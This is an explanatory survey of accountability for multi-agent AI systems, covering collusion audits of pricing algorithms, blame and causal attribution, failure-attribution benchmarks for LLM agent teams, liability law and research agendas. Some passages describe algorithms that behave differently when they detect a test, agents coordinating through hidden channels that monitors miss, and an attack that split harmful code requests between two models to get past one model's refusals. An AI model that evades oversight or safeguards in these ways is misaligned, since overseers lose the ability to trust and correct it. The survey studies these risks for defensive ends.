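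This happens because a high price can look like the best response of a seller with high costs. Against a competitor that charges 0.65, a price of 0.60 is the most profitable choice for a seller whose cost is 0.26. But no single cost justifies both prices of the seller in the earlier example, 0.30 and 0.66, and its regret is at least 0.006 whatever cost the auditor assumes.

The simulated comparison also leaves out the margin for sampling error. With 19 possible prices and random exploration in only 1% of rounds, the formula gives a margin of about 150 after a million rounds, while no price in the simulation exceeds 0.95. Under the complete rule, both sellers would fail at any assumed cost, and so would an honest seller with the same amount of data. The simulation therefore shows a weakness that would remain with unlimited data, but a real audit would first need enough data to reduce the margin.

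A regulator can narrow the range of costs by investigating which costs are reasonable in that market. It could also require pricing software suppliers to log the costs their customers enter.

### Other ways to audit a pricing agent

Both papers on the data audit compare it with alternatives, including a monitoring wrapper that Sylvain Chassang and Juan Ortner proposed in 2023. The seller attaches an extra program to its pricing algorithm so that the two together keep regret within a limit. The wrapper resembles a shield, but it limits missed profit instead of blocking unsafe actions.

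Auditors can also query the pricing policies directly, an approach between reading the code and watching the market. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) computes the prices that two frozen policies would set after every possible pair of prices, then draws a graph in which each pair leads to the next. If the sellers are colluding, many of the paths back to their usual prices should pass through one "punishment" state. Across 1,800 pairs of trained policies, the size of this bottleneck correlated at 0.67 with an index of collusive profit.

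Eschenbaum and Meylahn stress that a bottleneck is only a reason to investigate further. It may come from states the agents rarely visited in training, and the graph does not show whether prices are high. Sellers that respond to a price cut by charging low prices for ever can also escape detection. The number of questions also grows quickly with more sellers and longer memories. With 15 possible prices, two sellers that remember one round require 225 questions, while three sellers that remember two rounds require about 11 million.

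| Method | What the auditor needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code inspection | Source code and network weights | Takes expert time, may expose trade secrets and reveals little about a neural network's behaviour |
| Simulated tests | A copy of the software that runs | Covers only the inputs tried, and software can behave differently when it detects a test |
| Strategy graph | Answers from a frozen policy | Gives only grounds for suspicion and needs too many questions in large markets |
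| Monitoring wrapper | Control over how the seller runs its algorithm | Sellers have to change their systems, and the protection depends on which kind of regret it limits |
| Data audit | Logged probabilities, prices and sales | Needs very long logs, random prices and a narrow range of costs |

A pricing algorithm could recognise a simulated test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's emissions software did in official tests. The data audit avoids this risk by using records from the actual market. But it covers only the behaviour in those records, so a seller that tosses a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm passes if the coin selects the competitive one.

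It makes sense for a regulator that can obtain a copy of the software to start with simulated tests, and to use the data audit where sales are frequent and costs are well known.

### Pricing law in the United States and the European Union

The Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, applies to agreements, so competitors that keep prices high merely by responding to one another do not break it. As Hartline and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court called such tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful" in 1993. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when setting prices. A regret test is one possible answer, because a seller can pass it whatever its competitors do.

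The main US cases concern pricing software shared by competitors. In August 2024 the Justice Department sued RealPage, alleging that landlords exchanged confidential data through its rent-setting software. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software would no longer use competitors' non-public data when recommending rents, and RealPage could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2025 that competing Las Vegas hotels had not restrained trade merely by licensing the same pricing software.

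States and cities have gone further. In 2024, San Francisco banned rent-setting software that uses competitors' non-public data, and a New York law against software that coordinates rents took effect in December 2025. Since January 1, 2026, California has prohibited both using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy and coercing others to adopt its recommended prices. State rules are changing quickly, so a seller should check the current rules wherever it operates.

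Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits anticompetitive agreements and "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination. In the 2016 *Eturas* case, the operator of a booking system shared by travel agencies had announced a cap on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the announcement could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines add that a firm is liable for illegal pricing even if an algorithm chose the price.

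These rules apply much more clearly to shared data and software than to two agents that learn high prices separately, and none of them requires a seller to pass a regret test. Hartline and colleagues propose the test as a *per se* rule, under which failing would be illegal even without proof of harm to the market. Deciding which costs are plausible would fall under the *rule of reason*, the US courts' term for judging a practice in its context.

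### Use with other learning agents

The tests on frozen policies are the easiest to apply to other multi-agent systems. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recommend pairing agents with partners from other training runs, disturbing them in more than one direction and comparing them with random policies. For example, if a drone gives way after a teammate comes too close, a tester should check whether it also gives way after a harmless movement. Otherwise, the tester might mistake a general reaction to disturbance for a safety rule. A tester can calculate the best deviation exactly with 225 states, but in a larger system would have to train an attacker to search for it, and the attacker might miss it.

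The regret audit is harder to transfer. It needs logged action probabilities and a known reward, and it assumes that the action in one round does not change the conditions in the next. But a different limit on a speed sign would also have changed the traffic in later steps. An auditor could estimate the effect on whole episodes by multiplying the weights for each step, but the product grows quickly. If each of 20 actions had a probability of one half, a single matching episode would have a weight of about a million.

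Low regret shows that an agent pursued its own reward effectively. In a market, this tends to keep prices competitive, but among robots it does not rule out collisions. In the doorway equilibrium where each robot goes one time in five, neither robot has any regret, so both would pass a regret test despite their 4% collision rate. An auditor of robots therefore needs a separate limit on collisions.

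## Working out which agent was responsible

If two companies' robots collide in a shared warehouse and injure a visitor, an investigator may want to know which robot's action caused the collision, how much each robot's policy contributes to the warehouse's losses in general, and which company is liable for the injury. The answers can differ, because a robot with a good policy can still cause an accident through one action, and a company can be liable for a robot that behaved as intended.

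### How much each agent contributed

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams with one shared reward. They start from the team's inefficiency, which is the best return it could achieve minus the return it actually achieves:

Δ = J(π*) − J(π).

For any group of agents S, Δ(S) is the part of this loss that the group could recover by itself. To calculate it, the auditor gives the agents in S the best policies available to them and leaves everyone else's policies unchanged. A blame method turns these numbers into a score βᵢ for each agent i:

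- **Marginal contribution** blames each agent for what it could recover alone, Δ({i}).
- **The Shapley value** imagines correcting the agents one at a time in a random order. An agent's blame is the average gain when its turn comes.
- **The Banzhaf index** also averages the gain from correcting the agent, but gives equal weight to every group of other agents that might already have been corrected.
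- **Max-efficient rationality** hands out as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could recover by itself.

The Shapley value and the Banzhaf index share a formula,

βᵢ = Σ w(S) · [Δ(S ∪ {i}) − Δ(S)],

summed over all groups S that do not contain agent i. With n agents, the weight w(S) is |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! for Shapley and 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ for Banzhaf.

For example, three robots could earn a reward of 10 by pushing a pallet onto a truck. Two robots are enough to move it, but all three have learned to wait. Correcting one robot recovers none of the reward, while correcting any two recovers all of it.

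Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality both give each robot a blame of 0, because none could have moved the pallet alone. Under Shapley, correcting a robot makes a difference only if it comes second in the order, which happens a third of the time, so each robot's blame is 3.33. Under Banzhaf, the other two robots can form four groups: neither, one, the other or both. Correcting the third robot gains 10 in two of these four cases, so its blame is 5. The three robots' Banzhaf scores add up to 15, which is more than the team lost.

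### When improvement raises an agent's blame

The Shapley value accounts for the whole loss in the pallet example and treats the robots equally, but it can penalise an agent for improving. Suppose a delivery robot should bring parts to an assembly robot. Together they could earn 10, but the delivery robot always stays parked. The assembly robot can wait for parts, which earns nothing, or do a small job alone, which earns 2.

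If the assembly robot waits, the loss is 10. Correcting it before the delivery robot reduces the loss by 2, and correcting it afterwards has no effect, so its Shapley blame is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. If it switches to the small job, the loss falls to 8. Correcting it first now has no effect. Correcting the delivery robot first also has no effect, because the assembly robot isn't waiting for the parts, so correcting the assembly robot second removes the entire loss of 8. Its blame rises to (0 + 8)/2 = 4, although its new policy reduced the team's loss.

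Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this problem and also keep three properties: blame that adds up to the loss, equal blame for equal contributions, and no blame for agents whose correction never helps. Their method, average participation, assigns less blame than the full loss. For each group of agents, it divides what the group could recover equally among the members whose correction can make a difference, then averages over all non-empty groups. Each pallet robot gets 5 from each of its two pairs and 3.33 from the full team, which averages to 1.90 over the seven groups. The assembly robot's blame falls from 2.33 to 1.33 when it takes on the small job.

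| | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Max-efficient rationality | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame per pallet robot | 0 | 3.33 | 5 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Total never exceeds the loss | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Total equals the loss | no | yes | no | no | weaker form |
| No group gets more than it could recover | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Equal contributions get equal blame | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
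| No blame if correction never helps | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Improvement never raises blame | yes | no | no | no | weaker form |

Another test of the methods used a simulated grid where one agent steers and another can override it for a penalty. Marginal contribution and average participation gave the second agent the least blame when it had an accurate model of its partner, but Shapley and Banzhaf did not. Shapley is therefore a reasonable way to divide a known loss but a risky basis for punishing or retraining agents.

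All these methods take a lot of computation, because they require finding the best policies for every group they consider. Shapley, Banzhaf and average participation consider every possible group, which means 31 groups for five drones and about 1.5 × 10²⁰ for the 67 Nashville speed signs.

The auditor also has to know the agents' actual policies. When the researchers used estimated policies, the Shapley value typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. They therefore consider every policy consistent with the evidence and give each agent the lowest blame that any of those policies implies. No agent then gets more blame than it would if its policy were known, but the total blame shrinks as the evidence gets weaker. If the operator logs action probabilities, the auditor has less to estimate.

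### Which action caused the outcome

Inefficiency is an average over many runs, so it does not explain why a particular run ended badly. Courts often use the but-for test, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows how this test can go wrong when agents react to earlier events.

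In one example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water. The assassin poisons it at the first chance, sees at the second that the water is already poisoned, and does nothing. The victim dies. If the assassin had not poisoned the water at the first chance, they would have done so at the second, so the first action alone fails the but-for test. The victim survives only if both actions are fixed as "do not poison". Under this test, the cause is therefore a strange pair of actions: poisoning the water and later not poisoning it.

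A widely used definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl solves this by letting an analyst hold some actions fixed while changing the suspected cause. If the assassin still does nothing at the second chance, the victim would have survived without the poisoning at the first, so the poisoning is the cause.

But this definition can blame the wrong agent. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and an assassin who sees this poisons the wine. If the assassin's action stays fixed, putting the antidote in the wine would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. The bodyguard could not have prevented the death, though, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink had no antidote.

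Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that takes into account what each agent knew:

1. Find a set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome, with no unnecessary actions in it.
2. For each action in the set, compare what the agent knew when it acted with what it would have known in the changed run.
3. If the agent would have known the same things, the action is part of the cause. Otherwise it is only a background condition.

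The assassin with two chances would have known the same things in both runs at the first chance, so the poisoning is the cause. At the second chance, the assassin would have seen clean water instead of poisoned water, so doing nothing is a background condition. In the bodyguard example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's choice is not part of the cause.

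The same paper corrects a common measure of responsibility, which divides the number of an agent's actions in the cause by the total number of actions in the cause and the background condition. Under this measure, an assassin who would have tried again gets a responsibility of 1/2, while one who would have given up gets 1, making the more determined assassin appear less responsible. The paper's correction leaves an agent's own background actions out of the count, which gives both assassins 1.

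The choice of definition matters in longer runs too. In the card game Goofspiel, the agents took 12 actions in total, but most games had at least 13 causes, since a cause can combine several actions. Correcting for the flaws in the earlier definitions changed the agents' responsibility, and the largest total change was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure.

### Why an auditor needs a causal model

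All these tests depend on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. A Dec-POMDP gives the probability of each next state, which is not enough to determine this for a particular run.

Suppose a drone can pass a pillar on the left or the right, and half of the flights on each side crash. One drone goes left and crashes. If crashes come from gusts that hit both sides at once, the drone would have crashed on the right as well. If a crosswind makes exactly one side dangerous on each flight, the drone would have been safe on the right. Both explanations predict the same crash rates, so no record of actions and outcomes, however long, can distinguish them.

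A structural causal model settles the matter by assumption. It writes each state as a fixed function of the previous state, the agents' actions and a noise term:

Sₜ = g(Sₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₁, Uₜ).

To find out what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, the auditor works out which noise values are consistent with the actual run, changes that agent's action and reruns the model with those values.

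For a simulator, the code provides the function g, and the recorded random seeds provide the noise. The program still has to tie each random number to a particular event, because if the changed action makes it draw one extra number, every later random event, such as a gust of wind, may change too. For an accident on a real road, the auditor has to choose a causal model and should name it in the report.

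### How the effect of one action spreads

Even if a different action would have prevented the failure, its effect may depend heavily on how other agents would have responded. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates the part of the effect that comes through these responses from the part that comes through changes in the environment. In one example, an AI agent recommends a treatment for a simulated patient with sepsis in each round, and a clinician accepts or overrides it.

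In one run, the clinician accepts mechanical ventilation at step 10 and the treatment eventually fails. The effect of overriding that recommendation breaks down as follows:

1. Replace the ventilation with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, and let the AI and the clinician respond. The treatment succeeds with a probability of 82%.
2. Go back to ventilation at step 10, but make the AI and the clinician take the later actions they would have taken after vasopressors. The probability of success is about 37.4%. This is the effect that passes through the agents.
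3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The remaining 44.6 percentage points are the effect that passes through the patient's condition.

About 45.6% of the total effect therefore passes through the agents and 54.4% through the patient. The researchers use the Shapley value to divide the agents' share, attributing 26.5% of the total effect to the AI's responses and 19.1% to the clinician's own later decisions. They suggest that a clinician who has never worked with this version of the AI could not be expected to predict its responses, and so might bear 73.5% of the blame for the decision instead of all of it.

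These percentages depend on an assumption about how the noise works. Triantafyllou and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest calculating a range of possible effects instead of a single figure.

They also searched 600 failed treatments for single changes that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points, and found 8,728, an average of about 15 per treatment. With so many candidates, calling one action "the" cause is partly a matter of choice.

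### Finding the decisive step in a log

Several groups have tried to automate this search for teams of language-model agents, which were not trained together. The standard benchmark, Who&When, was introduced by Shaokun Zhang and colleagues in 2025 and contains the logs of 184 failed runs. For each run, experts marked the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In the tests published with the benchmark, the highest accuracy was 53.5% for naming the right agent and 14.2% for naming the right step.

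Later methods do much better, and several from 2026 trace how errors spread. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) converts the log into a graph showing which steps reused earlier results, and a language model then works backwards through the graph. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. It then uses a model to judge which of up to four candidate steps would have made the run succeed if corrected.

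*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. In one run, a program correctly found that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent introduced an error by misreading the result as Quincy and Honolulu, and later agents passed it on into the final answer.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the two parts of Who&When. Software assembled the teams in one part, and people designed the team in the other.

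| Method | Software-built teams: step | Software-built teams: agent | Human-designed team: step | Human-designed team: agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues | 55.2 | 71.2 | 29.3 | 63.8 |
| Guo and colleagues | 54.0 | 66.7 | 31.0 | 58.6 |
| Liao and colleagues | 50.0 | 66.7 | 32.8 | 74.1 |

The differences in step accuracy are too small to rank the methods. The human-designed part has only 58 logs, so the three step scores correspond to 17, 18 and 19 correct answers. Naming the right agent is easier than finding the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that an agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

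The best methods from 2025 were almost as accurate. In the comparison by Bakish and colleagues, RAFFLES identified the right step in 51.6% of cases for the software-built teams, and A2P did so in 29.3% of cases for the human-designed team.

Better language models account for part of the progress since the first tests. When asked to read the whole log and name the step, GPT-4o was right 15.9% of the time on the software-built teams, and Claude Opus 5 was right 46.4% of the time. The graph that Bakish and colleagues use raised Opus's accuracy by another 8.8 points. The method can matter more with an older model, since Liao and colleagues reached 50% with GPT-4o.

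The labels in Who&When are expert judgements, and nobody reran the teams to confirm that correcting the marked step would have made the run succeed. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this weakness. Its developers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). Guo and colleagues found the step with the inserted error in 80.9%, 65.4% and 56.6% of cases for three types of team.

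An inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, because the run was sound until that point. For one type of team, the logs also revealed the answer in 636 of 811 runs, because a second record still contained the original text. Guo and colleagues removed this record before testing. Anyone comparing scores on this benchmark should check whether other researchers did the same.

Teams of agents trained with reinforcement learning usually leave no written reasoning for a language model to read. But a developer with a simulator can correct a suspected step and rerun the team. The result is stronger evidence of which agent was responsible than a language model's opinion of the log.

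### When several explanations are valid

In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) object that a failure may have several valid explanations. For example, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will blame the step where they started writing code. Another may think it was reasonable to start with code and blame a later bug.

In 289 runs, three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. These figures overstate their disagreement about the main cause, because each expert could mark any number of steps. Two experts may agree on the most serious error and differ only on how many smaller ones to list.

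The researchers therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them, and score models on how well they reproduce the ranking. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 for software-built teams and 0.44 for the human-designed team, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random guessing. In and colleagues conclude that models did poorly on Who&When because it accepts only one right answer, not because of the models' limitations. That is probably only part of the explanation, since newer models also do much better on the original benchmark.

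*DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, even though their errors were deliberately inserted. For debugging, a ranked list of suspect steps with reasons is more useful than a single verdict. A method that misses the marked step in about half to two thirds of natural failures is too unreliable to be used to decide who pays for an accident.

### Harm with no decisive step

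Holding a company to account requires connecting the agents' actions to the people behind them. Reid and colleagues describe several ways this can fail with language-model agents. Information about a decision may be spread over several agents, with no single record of the whole. An agent tends to treat a task it receives as authorised, so an instruction may pass through several agents without anyone checking where it came from. Agents can also start other agents that exist only briefly.

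They recommend that an identifiable party answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the limits on its behaviour. That helps when one agent made a clear mistake. But they also warn that some harm has no single point of failure, because it comes from behaviour that no agent shows on its own. In the simple case of the pallet, correcting any one robot would have changed nothing, so there is no decisive error to find.

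Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, define an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. If no agent had such an action, there is a responsibility gap. In many US states, for example, a clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare a prisoner from execution. If both refuse, there is a gap, because neither could have saved the prisoner alone. In the doorway collision, by contrast, each robot could have prevented the collision by waiting, so both are responsible.

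A designer can sometimes close a gap by changing the order of decisions. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a woman and two men forget to coordinate their costumes for a dance contest whose rules require the woman to match one of the men. If all three choose at once, nobody can guarantee a match. If the woman chooses last, after seeing the men's costumes, she can always match one, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified. Changing the order does not help in the clemency case, because either party's refusal is final. Checking a large system for gaps is also hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that the problem is Π₃-complete, which computer scientists believe makes it harder than any problem in NP.

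### Liability when several companies are involved

Software cannot pay damages, so liability falls on people and companies. In a negligence case, the injured visitor usually has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. Courts already have rules for several common difficulties:

- **Several companies were careless.** Under joint and several liability, the visitor can claim the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek contributions from the others. US states differ on this. California applies the rule to economic losses such as medical bills, but limits each defendant to its own share of losses such as pain and suffering.
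- **Nobody can tell which careless company caused the harm.** In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters had fired carelessly and one of them had hit a third man. The California Supreme Court held both liable unless either could prove that he had not caused the injury. The same reasoning could apply to two careless operators whose logs are too poor to show whose robot was at fault.
- **Each company's carelessness was enough by itself.** If two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, the but-for test clears both. US courts generally treat each fire as a cause.

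If every company took reasonable care and the harm came only from how their agents interacted, a negligence claim may fail altogether.

Product liability can help because it does not require proof of carelessness. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the directive lets the injured person claim the full amount from any of them. To decide whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effects of other products used with it, both of which matter for learning agents that share a space. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

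The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, importers and other suppliers. It generally doesn't cover a company that only operates the robots, unless the company has substantially modified them. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, so claims against operators still depend mostly on national law.

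Companies that share a warehouse can agree in advance who compensates an injured person and how to divide the cost, perhaps using one of the blame methods above. No such agreement covers agents that meet on a public road. Great Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 separates compensation from the search for the cause. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person first and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible.

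## What the published research agendas propose

Five documents published between 2023 and 2026 list research that would fill many of the gaps described so far. Two concern trained control policies, and three mainly concern language-model agents that interact across organisations.

### The problem each agenda puts first

Control engineers start from the conflict between proving that a system is safe and scaling it up. In *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023), Kunal Garg and colleagues conclude that no existing method is provably safe, scalable, computationally practical and suitable for a wide range of tasks. The usual remedy is to split a team into parts, but some requirements are hard to check part by part. A verifier can check each robot separately for collisions with walls, but it has to check robots at least in pairs for collisions with each other. Checking pairs is also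 enough to verify that a team stays in radio contact, but only if the same robots always communicate with each other. If the links can change, the verifier has to consider the whole network.

Marzari and colleagues, writing in July 2026, focus on policies with memory and on cooperative teams. They ask when checks on single agents are enough to show that a team is safe, and how a proof should treat coordination that depends on the agents' hidden states. They also note that verification over several steps has no standard benchmarks, which makes methods hard to compare.

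The other three agendas start from interactions between agents. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) object that developers test AI systems in isolation, although these systems will soon interact with one another. The report, by 44 researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, distinguishes three failures: agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, agents with different goals come into conflict, and agents cooperate where they should compete. An agent that faithfully serves its owner can take part in any of these.

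*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) focuses primarily on attackers. It argues that secure agents can form an insecure system, and that some agents could coordinate in secret even if an overseer reads every message. The Australian AI Safety Institute's August 2026 report, by Reid and colleagues, examines who is able to act in three settings. One organisation may control all the agents, several organisations may share a set of rules, or strangers' agents may meet with no common authority. An operator has fewer controls of its own in each successive setting.

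| Agenda | Projects it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Better ways to split teams, proofs that allow for changing teams and delayed messages, safety without deadlock | Records and responsibility are not among its open problems |
| Marzari and colleagues | Proofs that consider only feasible histories, methods for rare failures and for newer network designs | Its formal definition covers only cooperative teams |
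| Hammond and colleagues | Multi-agent tests, agent identities, ways to undo actions, "reward reports" on agents that keep learning | None of its 40 research directions is about proving properties of trained policies |
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | Secure protocols, traceable data, monitoring, containment, benchmarks in which attackers and defenders both adapt | Fixed controllers with simple dynamics |
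| Reid and colleagues | Shared test environments, identity services, emergency stops across platforms, incident sharing | The authors do not claim that it applies to narrow reinforcement learning |

Two funding programmes support work on interactions between agents. In June, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a fund of up to $10 million, with single grants of up to $1 million. The fund is run with the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Schmidt Sciences names the report by Hammond and colleagues as one of three papers that inspired the call.

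The larger programme is ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, which has nearly £50 million in funding. It pays for open-source tools, basic research and an "Arena", a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, operate machines and sell real products. In the research strand, ARIA is seeking work that turns "empirical security into provable guarantees", which is close to what the control engineers want. Before the main programme, ARIA also funded short projects, including one on formally verified coordination between agents.

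### Worst-case proof or statistical evidence

Proof matters most where failures are rare or deliberate, because random tests are likely to miss them. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add that monitoring may be unable to distinguish some harmful coordination from ordinary behaviour, even with more data of the same kind. A proved limit on what the agents can do, such as a cap on the money they can move, holds whether or not anyone detects the coordination.

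A proof often covers a simpler system than the one in operation. Garg and colleagues give the example of a training method that provably keeps a team within its safety limits after every update. The proof assumes that the first policy is already safe, that the value estimates are exact and that the algorithm solves each optimisation problem exactly, none of which is certain in practice. They also report that practitioners tend to avoid safe learning methods because these are harder to implement. Statistical tests, by contrast, measure the software that will run, and they are often faster. On one benchmark cited by Marzari and colleagues, a method with no false alarms found 79% of a policy's unsafe region in 11 minutes, while a sampling method found 90% in about one minute with an error of 0.3%.

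It makes sense to prove properties of the small component that has final control over an action, such as the mask on the Nashville speed signs, and to use test runs to estimate how the whole system performs. The runs should also check the proof's assumptions, such as how fast a robot brakes.

### Securing each agent or governing their interactions

The best evidence for governing interactions is an experiment by Jones and colleagues, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe. An attacker tried to get code with security holes from two models. The more capable one, Claude 3 Opus, refused openly harmful requests, and the weaker one, which had its safeguards removed, lacked the skill. With either model alone, the attacker succeeded less than 3% of the time. Giving the difficult but harmless-looking parts to Claude 3 Opus and the harmful parts to the weaker model raised the success rate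 to 43%, a risk that separate safety tests of the two models would not have revealed.

The case for securing each agent is that its operator can do so without anyone else's consent. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can impose rules on every agent in an open environment. An operator can still treat all other agents as untrusted, restrict its own agents' tools and cap their spending.

Controls on interactions can also make agents worse at their tasks. In one test reported by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, researchers tried to destroy hidden signals by rewriting every message between agents that were developing simple games. The number of fully successful projects fell from 15 out of 50 to 3 or 4, depending on the method, and some hidden channels survived. Changing the individual agents worked better in a simulated chemical laboratory with seven agents, where researchers gave each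 agent a false memory of having refused a malicious instruction and warned its colleagues. The share of runs without an explosion rose from 76.7% to 90.0%, which is still far too low for a real laboratory, and the agents remained as willing to accept harmless but unusual requests. The two tests involved different tasks and threats, so they do not show that one approach is better in general.

An operator that controls the whole system should use both. On a public road, an operator controls only its own agents and cannot count on rules that others have not yet adopted.

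### Small models or large populations

Researchers who study small systems can calculate exact answers and identify which assumption caused a failure. Many systems trained with reinforcement learning also have a limited task and a single operator, so this work applies directly to them. Developers also have little basis for predicting how a thousand robots will behave if they cannot explain why two collided at a doorway.

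Some failures appear only in large or varied populations, and a full model of an open environment soon goes out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent tested in a marketplace with a few other agents. Six months later, it may be competing for scarce places with dozens of agents whose strategies may have changed. Waiting for a complete model would mean leaving such systems unstudied while companies deploy them.

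Garg and colleagues describe a compromise for very large groups of identical robots. Researchers model the density of the whole swarm instead of each robot's position, and require the density to be zero wherever there is an obstacle. Adding robots then does not make the calculation harder. But because the model does not track individual robots, researchers cannot use it to check whether two of them will collide. It also does not suit agents with different designs and owners.

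A robot operator can use findings from language-model populations to decide what to test, such as whether agents still check their work in a larger team, but those findings don't provide failure rates for the operator's robots.

### Progress on three proposals

**Policies with memory.** Researchers have results for small networks. Hosseini and colleagues can verify small teams over a few steps. Marzari and Marchesini discard impossible hidden states, which partly answers the question of how to handle feasible histories.

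Marzari and colleagues note that even with a perfect test for whether a hidden state is feasible, describing all the unsafe ones exactly is #P-hard. This means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, which is generally harder than finding one. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, add another difficulty because they lack the piecewise-linear structure that many verifiers rely on and take histories of varying length as input.

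**Shared evaluations.** In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no security tests of the most advanced models that went beyond individual systems. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list several benchmarks that have appeared since. TAMAS covers six kinds of attack, including impersonation and collusion, and PEAR tests teams in which one agent plans and others carry out the plan. The studies by Srinivasan and colleagues and by Paliskara and colleagues also examine teams of agents, but in both, one group of researchers set up all the agents.

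Reid and colleagues propose a more demanding exercise, in which several organisations enter their own agents in a realistic environment, run them for long periods and share the results. Commercial secrecy is an obstacle, but Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments could help developers cooperate. ARIA's Arena is a step towards this. ARIA had planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects it to open in early 2027. Because it will host competitions with prizes, its results may be a better guide to what the best teams can achieve than to how often ordinary products fail.

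Until shared tests exist, a company can simulate the agents it expects its system to meet. The results depend heavily on its guesses about those agents, just as results in the cooking game depended on the tester's choice of partners.

**Identity and shared records.** Progress has been most visible in payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks on both sides recognise that an AI agent made a purchase. Card networks already have members, rules and a central authority, which agents on the open internet lack. According to Reid and colleagues, the technical standards for digital credentials are mature, but agents have no widely trusted issuer. They compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically.

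Withdrawing a credential is also difficult without a central service that everyone consults. Current systems make credentials expire quickly, which is awkward for agents that run for months. Reid and colleagues propose joining records across companies by having each company sign the log of its own agents' actions and use identifiers that the others can check. A signature commits the company to a record but, like a hash chain, cannot show that the record is true.

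For agents that keep learning, the credential or the signed log also has to identify the policy version.

### Questions for a buyer or regulator

A buyer can first ask who controls the agents its system will interact with, and then which unsolved problems the system's safety argument depends on.

| The safety argument depends on | Open problem | What to ask for now |
|---|---|---|
| Long runs by policies with memory | Practical proofs for whole teams | A shield with its own proof, and failure rates from independent runs |
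| A team whose size or radio links change | Proofs that cover every arrangement | A limit on team size, and tests at each permitted size with lost and delayed messages |
| Another company's agents behaving well | Shared evaluations | Joint tests before launch and after every significant update |
| Tracing an accident across companies | Common identities and compatible records | A contract that requires shared clocks, signed logs and policy versions |
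| Detecting secret coordination | Reliable detection | Limits on money, tools and access that hold even if nobody detects it |
| Stopping a failure that spreads between operators | Emergency stops and rollback across platforms | Local stops, spending limits and a delay before important actions become final |

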